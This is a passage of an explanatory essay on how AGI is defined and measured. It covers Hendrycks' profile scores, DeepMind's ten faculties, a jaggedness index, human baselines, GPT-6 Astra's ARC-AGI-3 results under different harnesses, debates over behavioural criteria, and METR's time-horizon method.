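The idea is sensible, since someone with severe amnesia may reason well and still need help every day. But the results depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5's current profile a mean of about 15%. Replacing them with one-thousandth would give about 31%, although both replacements represent practically no memory. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because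 there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated tests to match.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a complete lack of memory storage, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. However, no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

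Reynolds also objects that graders test each ability only once, so they can't tell a lasting ability from a temporary one. New weights would not fix this. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the profile shows only the 70%. He proposes repeating the tests after a delay and under different conditions.

### What a well-educated adult would score

Full marks require more than most people associate with a good education. The example tasks include a contest algebra problem, questions about the role of Iran's Guardian Council and ancient Greek sculpture, and a short video of somebody typing. An earlier blog post, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, objects to all such standards, arguing that people are the usual examples of general intelligence, so a definition that most people fail must be flawed.

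Hendrycks and colleagues reply that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, and that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a college degree. They also say they test for abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not for the combined expertise of all such people.

But few people may have all the abilities on a test, even if most people have each one. If a test covered 40 unrelated abilities and 95% of educated adults had each one, only 13% would have all 40 (0.95⁴⁰). Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the share would be higher, but many well-educated adults would still score below 100%.

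The reply therefore makes the standard clearer but moves it further from the ordinary meaning of "human-level". To rank GPT-5 against people, researchers would need to know what people score. If a typical graduate scored 85%, a machine with 90% would do better than most graduates but still not count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

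### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind had already tried to define AGI by comparison with people. *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues there, rates systems by both performance and breadth. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The framework does not include a set of tests for these levels.

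In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to carry out the comparison. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Burnell and colleagues add two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Their list does not include mathematics or speed, which are separate domains in *A Definition of AGI*. They recommend measuring speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

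The test questions should be private, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. An independent body should check the questions and the results. Each faculty needs several kinds of task, some easy for people and some hard, because a model may do well on one format by exploiting its quirks. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of these people that the system outperforms.

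According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. Burnell and colleagues would want further checks even on a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, because no sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

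Most people would not pass the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one person in 11 would be. The other ten would have what the framework calls a significant weakness. A system that passed this test would be more evenly capable than most people.

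A system exactly at the median on each of the ten faculties does at least as well as half the sample on each one, but not the same half each time, so it might not match half the sample on all ten. If the correlations between faculties were 0.5, only one person in 11 would be below it on everything. The 99th percentile has a much clearer meaning. At most 1% of the sample can beat a system at that level on any one faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on one or more of the ten. It therefore equals or surpasses at least 90% of the sample on all ten.

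The March 2026 paper contains no results for real systems, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build them.

### The jaggedness index

A profile can also show how differently a system's strengths are distributed from people's. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, reduce this to a single number. They first convert each score to human standard deviations, which measure how far the system is from the human average relative to the spread among people:

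$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

- x is the system's score on task i.
- μ (mu) is the average human score on that task.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the human scores.

They then clip the results, for example by changing anything above 3 to 3 and anything below −3 to −3. Without this step, one task on which a machine was thousands of times better than people would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

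$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

- z′ is a clipped score, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores.
- N is the number of tasks.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, human contestants averaged 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the first version of the ARC visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini scored 41%, which gives (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02, or 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

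Neither number needs clipping. Their mean is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. The last row of this table applies the same calculation to an imaginary model with perfect scores on both tests:

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| A perfect model | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

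Gemini 3 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at both tasks, and its profile is smoother because it improved more at the one where the older model was weak. But it could hardly have improved as much in mathematics, where the older model already had 13.20 of the 15 marks. Even the perfect model doesn't get an index of zero, because full marks are further above the human average on one test than on the other. The index therefore partly reflects how hard the tests are for people.

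Morris and colleagues use two tasks only to illustrate the method, and a different pair could give a very different index. The two human groups were also selected differently, since AIME contestants have already done well in an earlier contest, while the people who solved the puzzles were not chosen for skill. Most ordinary adults would solve few or no AIME problems. If comparing the models with ordinary adults raised both mathematics scores to the limit of 3, the index would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models would then look more jagged, though Gemini 3 Pro would still be the smoother of the two.

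A machine that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would have an index of zero, because clipping would reduce both results to 3. The index is therefore useful for finding where a machine is still near or below human level, but it doesn't measure differences between results more than 3 standard deviations above it.

### AGI as a floor with spikes above it

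Morris and colleagues think AGI is still a useful idea even if a system's abilities are uneven. They propose that a system's level of AGI should depend on its weakest abilities, even when others are much stronger. A system could then be "Competent" overall while programming far better than any expert.

This gives "human-level" a definite meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone weights the abilities. It also explains why the date of AGI might matter less than people expect. Morris and colleagues argue that very jagged systems could transform parts of society long before their floor reached human level. For example, a spike in programming could speed up AI research. They add that a system probably needs some minimum of memory and planning before a spike has much effect. A rising floor, they say, also makes it more likely that a system can carry out complex plans, including dangerous ones.

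However, the floor is a poor measure of progress. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, it was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though the total more than doubled and the reasoning score rose from zero to seven points.

The floor also depends on the list of abilities. Reynolds points out that *A Definition of AGI* treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, while the CHC model, as he describes it, has one broad ability for both. Combining them would give GPT-5 a score of 20% for long-term memory. Without any improvement in the model's memory, its floor would rise from zero to 20%, and its total, over nine equal domains, from 57% to 61%.

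A system may also have an ability but not use it reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group.

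Most of this drop would be expected from occasional mistakes. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Still, a few errors on very easy questions matter if a job involves hundreds of them. Kelly and colleagues call consistency on such questions the "reliability floor". It differs from a system's weakest ability, and it doesn't measure DeepMind's ten faculties.

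### Whether human faculties suit machines

Psychologists identified the CHC abilities by studying how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, is a good measure of human reasoning partly because nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that the original test was largely measuring those models' vision.

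GPT-5's scores for working memory have the same problem. It earned 2 of 2 points for text, 0 of 2 for sound, and 1 of 4 for images. Its overall score of 4 out of 10 doesn't show that it had a good memory for text and a poor one for almost everything else. Sorting its abilities by type of input would describe it more accurately than sorting them by human faculty. Vision was still a weakness in late 2026, when it accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded.

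Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, add that psychologists design their tests for human adults. Many of these tests are short, and a model has probably seen them or something similar in training. A model might pass a test of whether it understands other people's beliefs by recognising a familiar kind of story, but fail when the story is new. Human tests also tend to leave out basic abilities that every adult has but a machine may lack.

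A list of human faculties can also miss what machines do differently. Morris and colleagues warn of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which researchers look only for humanlike strengths and weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues accept that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers, and expect to revise their list. *a bad definition of agi* raises a concern about machines that think in an unfamiliar way, such as a group of four simple systems that are intelligent only when they work together. A test that switched off the links between them would detect no intelligence.

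Human faculties are still the right categories for deciding whether a machine can match people at everything people can do. A machine that can't learn from experience as people can has not matched them, however well it does other things. The categories are much less reliable for predicting where a machine will fail, because a low score may come from the test's format and a high score from practice on similar questions.

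Prunty and colleagues therefore rate how much each question demands of each of 18 capabilities, including working memory and the ability to understand physical space. They compare this with measuring a high jumper. Knowing that she can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because a coach can then predict how she will do at three metres. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees how important each capability was to their work. The resulting scores can rank the systems for a job, but they don't show whether the best one is good enough to do it.

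## Comparing machines with people on the same tasks

To judge whether a system has reached human level, researchers need to know how people do on the same tasks, but the groups they test differ a great deal from study to study, and sometimes within one. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI models on visual games and puzzles, uses three human baselines. One comes from a study of 486 members of the public, another from 106 people recruited online, and a third from 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. A model that matched all three would be level with the public on one task and with graduates on another.

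Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* lists some of the faults they found: small or convenient samples, tests that gave people and models different questions, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. Such faults can change the conclusion about whether a model outperforms people. For example, if 16 people average 90% on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the true average for people like them could easily be 5 points higher or lower, so we couldn't tell whether a model that scores 93% is better than that average.

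Time limits and motivation also affect how people score. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave volunteers two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. Someone who got seven right might have got eleven with more time, whereas a language model can read all 13 almost instantly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC puzzles, paid its human testers $5 for each game they solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a few testers abandoned hard games to try more of the easy ones, and that the foundation excluded their sessions.

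*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people they tested and how the human test differed from the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and to justify whatever comparison they use instead.

### A scale for the whole world's population

Peter Romero and colleagues, who wrote *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want a standard that doesn't depend on who happened to take a test. They place each question on a scale according to how many of the world's people would answer it correctly:

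$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

- L is the level of the question.
- p is the share of the world's population that would succeed.
- B is the base, the number that divides this share at each step up the scale.

If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and one in a thousand a level 3 question.

Romero and colleagues start from an existing set of rubrics, which rate how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities. They then estimate a separate base for each ability by checking how quickly success falls as the rating rises. The bases turn out to be very different:

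| Ability | Base | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.2 | about 1 in 5,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 1 in 4 |

A system at level 3 for both knowledge and comprehension might therefore look equally capable in both, even though that level of knowledge is rare among people and that level of comprehension is fairly common. After correcting for this difference, Romero and colleagues find that current AI models rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities. The bases for this correction are rough, however, because the tests contain few very hard questions. For social cognition, questions rated as harder actually turned out to be easier.

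Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the results. In an international survey, 19% of 15-year-olds correctly answered one of the questions, about a man's walking speed. The model reads the question and a description of the students, then estimates what share of everyone alive would get it right, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and how much people forget.

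To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, it was 12 to 16 points.

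For comparison, making no adjustment (assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup) gives an average error of 0.068 on ICAR, so the language models cut the error by about half. On TIMSS, making no adjustment gives an error of 0.129. Only two of the five language models did better, both by less than one percentage point. The models' estimates also correlated less well with the true results (0.53 to 0.71) than the unadjusted figures did (0.83).

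The correlation between predicted and true results was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland and Egypt. The method therefore works worst for the people least like the usual test-takers, and a world scale needs good estimates for exactly those people.

Even with a perfect estimate, researchers would have to choose whom to count. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so Romero and colleagues accept that matching it may be easier than matching healthy, educated adults, the kind of baseline Google DeepMind proposes. They regard the world's population as a unit of measurement, like the metre, not as a target. Once the scale exists, researchers can place graduates, children or a machine on it and compare any two of them. This is a good approach because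 it lets readers choose the comparison instead of accepting the one a laboratory found convenient.

### How wide the human range is

The choice of which people to compare with a machine would matter less if people differed little in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the rest of the scale of intelligence. On that view, AI might pass from one to the other very quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues instead that the human range is substantial compared with the range of intelligence below it.

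AI Impacts has also estimated how long AI took to cross the human range at particular tasks:

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | better than any person | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner | better than any person | more than 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner | better than any person | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner | high professional | about 21 years |
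| Classifying images | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the period from 1957, when a program reached a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded that of any person. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, nine years earlier, but winning one match doesn't show that a player is better overall. The Go estimate ends in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, warns that the early data are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments. The chess figures for the 1950s are also unreliable. The StarCraft estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and the figures for draughts and images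 also come from AI Impacts (2020).

Chess ratings give another measure of the range of human ability. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points as the opponent does. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2882, so a beginner rated 800 could expect about one point from 160,000 games against him. In July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, only 676 points above Carlsen's highest. The comparison is approximate because programs and people mostly play in separate pools, but it suggests that the gap between the beginner and Carlsen was about three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and the program.

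The width of the human range also depends on what researchers measure. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people at abilities that have a natural unit, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. But a runner who is 5% faster than her rivals will win nearly every race, so the range can be much wider when researchers count wins instead of measuring speed.

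The number of years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how much money and computing power developers have, so it is an imperfect measure of the range's width. Image classifiers took only three years, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated about five for technical and scientific tests. But the games show that the human range can be very wide. For nearly half a century, "human-level" could have described almost any chess program, including many that would have lost to an ordinary club player.

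### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 tests people and machines under more similar conditions than most benchmarks do. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. Twenty-five of the games are public, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the rest private so that developers can't prepare for them.

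The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game for the first time. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

An individual person does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. The first ARC test had a similar gap. According to *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, online workers averaged 64% on its public evaluation tasks, but for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten assigned workers succeeded. So "humans can do this" may be true of a small group even when most of its members fail.

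The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level that an AI system completes, the formula compares its number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a level the system doesn't complete scores zero.

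The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number, but found that this gave too much weight to luck. The median is still demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck. In one public game, only two of 12 players finished the last level, so the baseline for that level came from those two alone. To score 100%, a system has to finish every game about as efficiently as the typical person who succeeds, which few people could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

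### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the full test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Astra's two scores in September, 62.7% and 99.9%, are both for the same 55 private games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for several settings of how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
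|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of letting them overflow. Using the adapter made more difference than increasing reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum effort in the standard harness.

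Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which still shows a very large improvement.

A fair comparison with people is harder because testers can't take away a person's memory. The standard harness makes Astra play somewhat like a person who forgets every thought after each move and has to rely on brief notes. The adapter removes that handicap, so it seems the better way to compare the system with human players. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also tests whether a model can pick out what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard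 harness, and it now publishes scores from both setups.

Its original case against special harnesses was about ones tailored to particular games. Duke University researchers had designed one around a few of the public games. In early tests, it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left the score at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter contains nothing about the games, and any developer can use the same settings for other work. It therefore doesn't give Astra a strategy, although the 99.9% is still the score of a model and its software together.

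A harness can also give a machine tools that the human players lacked. In another test, Astra could write and run programs, and it built a maze solver and a planner for one game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games from very little play. Its score in the standard harness was probably also above the average person's. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people comes from the public games, and the private ones are harder for people too.

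However, the action count leaves out thinking, and the human players had at most 30 minutes for each game. It also leaves out money. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it, or roughly $35 per success on the public games. In AI Impacts' terms, Astra's play was human-level at any cost but not at human cost.

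### Why ARC Prize does not call a perfect score AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize says that this isn't proof of AGI and that it said so when it launched the test. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of what people learn lacks these features. For example, someone starting a new job has to learn what colleagues want, and may never find out whether a decision was the best one.

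This kind of test is meant to find skills that people have and machines lack. If a machine fails under fair conditions at something most people find easy, it hasn't reached human level at everything, but a machine that passes may still lack other skills that people have. ARC Prize intends to replace its tests as machines master them, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

ARC Prize had not promised to call the winner AGI, so this is not moving the goalposts, although it looks like it. But ARC Prize had earlier been less cautious about treating low scores as evidence that AGI had not arrived. When it announced its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Those low scores were weaker evidence than ARC Prize implied, because part of the gap between machines and people came from the harness.

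Efficient play also doesn't show where the efficiency came from. By Chollet's definition, a system that practised thousands of similar games in training would deserve less credit than one that had never seen anything like them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in an earlier test, Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and, in its reasoning, matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours without being told the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data in training. This is partly why it designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to be unlike the public ones.

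### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is what they can do. A fluent French speaker with a sore throat may fail an oral exam, but her French is as good as ever. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. A machine may fail because of a limit that has little to do with the ability in question, so a fair test should place similar limits on both.

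In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games this way. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

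The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of two ways to underrate a machine. Testers may overlook something incidental that prevents it from using an ability it has. They may also dismiss a successful method just because people don't use it. Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the games. Most players wouldn't do this, but that is no reason to conclude that Astra didn't understand the games.

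If taken too far, the distinction could excuse every failure, since a defender can always say that better software would reveal a hidden ability. We can limit this by checking what the extra help contains. Returning a model's own earlier thoughts gives it no information about the game that it hadn't already worked out, so any improvement is evidence of competence that the test missed. A harness with a strategy for the game supplies some of the competence, so its designers deserve part of the credit. By this standard, Sol was better at the games than its 13.3% score suggested. It was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so the harness explains only part of its weakness.

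An employer may care only about the system's performance with the software it will use. Competence matters more when the claim is about whether a model has an ability at all, and one low score in one harness can't show that the ability is missing.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They are two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, and their article appeared in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra. Their central argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we judge whether other people understand something by what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way.

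Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that a system doesn't have to be perfect or omniscient, because no person is, and that it doesn't have to think as people do. In an account for the university, Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is already more than we ask of a person.

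The top level has since come into question too. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped to formalise and check the proof, but a more capable internal model found it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them.

In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour can't define intelligence. A large enough look-up table could store a good reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any written test, but only the people who compiled it would be intelligent. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says we also know they have human brains and aren't cheating. He compares this with judging fruit in a shop. A quick look is usually enough,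 but not if you know that someone has stocked the shelves with convincing fakes.

The example shows that right answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it is less informative about real machines. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 letters and spaces, far more than the atoms in the visible universe, so no real system could store a reply to each. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. A stored list of answers is a poor explanation when a system of limited size does well at private games it has never seen.

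His objection also matters less if "human-level" refers only to performance. If a table answered everything as well as a person does, it would match human performance regardless of what went on inside it. Someone could use it to translate a contract without settling whether it was intelligent.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, makes a related objection. He argues that we know how language models work, because people built them to predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. We have no such explanation for people. He would accept that a machine was generally intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did. This standard seems impossible to meet, since a program's code and data account for everything it does, however clever it is. Oddly, it would also put people's intelligence in doubt once neuroscientists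 fully explained the brain.

The charge that Chen and colleagues change their definition is more damaging. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do. But when critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement an "anthropocentric bias". They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Story answers that such an alien might be intelligent and still not meet their definition, because it couldn't do some of the things people do.

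They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for a few exceptions. But they make a similar exception for learning speed. Critics complain that language models need far more examples than children do, and Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. This is true of chess, but learning quickly from a few examples is itself a human ability, and for Chollet it is what intelligence means. Each exception may be reasonable, but together they determine whether machines count as having human-level intelligence. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, concludes that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

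We also need more evidence of ability from machines than from people. Human abilities occur together, so we can safely assume that a person who wins a gold medal in mathematics remembers yesterday and can learn a simple new game. We can't assume the same of a machine that wins one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, yet even with improved memory settings it scored below the average tester on two-dimensional puzzle games. Asking for separate evidence of each of a machine's abilities is therefore not a double standard.

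Chen and colleagues make a good case that today's models have a broad, general kind of intelligence, especially against critics who say that no behaviour could show it. But their evidence doesn't establish that one system can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can, because olympiads and doctoral-level problems leave out too many of those tasks.

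## Measuring by the length and value of work

Few jobs involve olympiad problems or puzzle games, so some researchers instead measure how much human work an AI system can take over. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The result is a number of hours, which is easier to interpret than a score out of 100.

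### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program can check whether an attempt at each task has succeeded.

METR first pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and they work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the two times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

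Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records whether it passes or fails. As METR explains in a review of its own method, it then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

- p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the length of the task for a person.
- h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.
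- β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses.

Because the curve uses the logarithm of the length, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any chosen success rate:

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5's figures from August 2025 are now only of historical interest, but they show how the formula works. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put the model's horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or a quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β). Solving this gives a β of about 0.81, and the formula then gives the horizon at other success rates:

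| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

A headline figure of over two hours therefore corresponded to a horizon of nine minutes for anyone who needed the work to be right nine times out of ten. The last row is only what the curve implies, because METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

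A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer can't lengthen a task by repeating it, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

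### The November 2026 update

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

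The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The old suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR had warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR has now added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

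Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and many fail or give up. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Faisal writes that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. A claim that Astra can do a week of human work therefore depends largely on somebody's judgement of how long the work would take a person.

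METR compared earlier estimates with measured times and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of its best figure for the true length. So a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated, which probably makes the best models' horizons look longer than they are.

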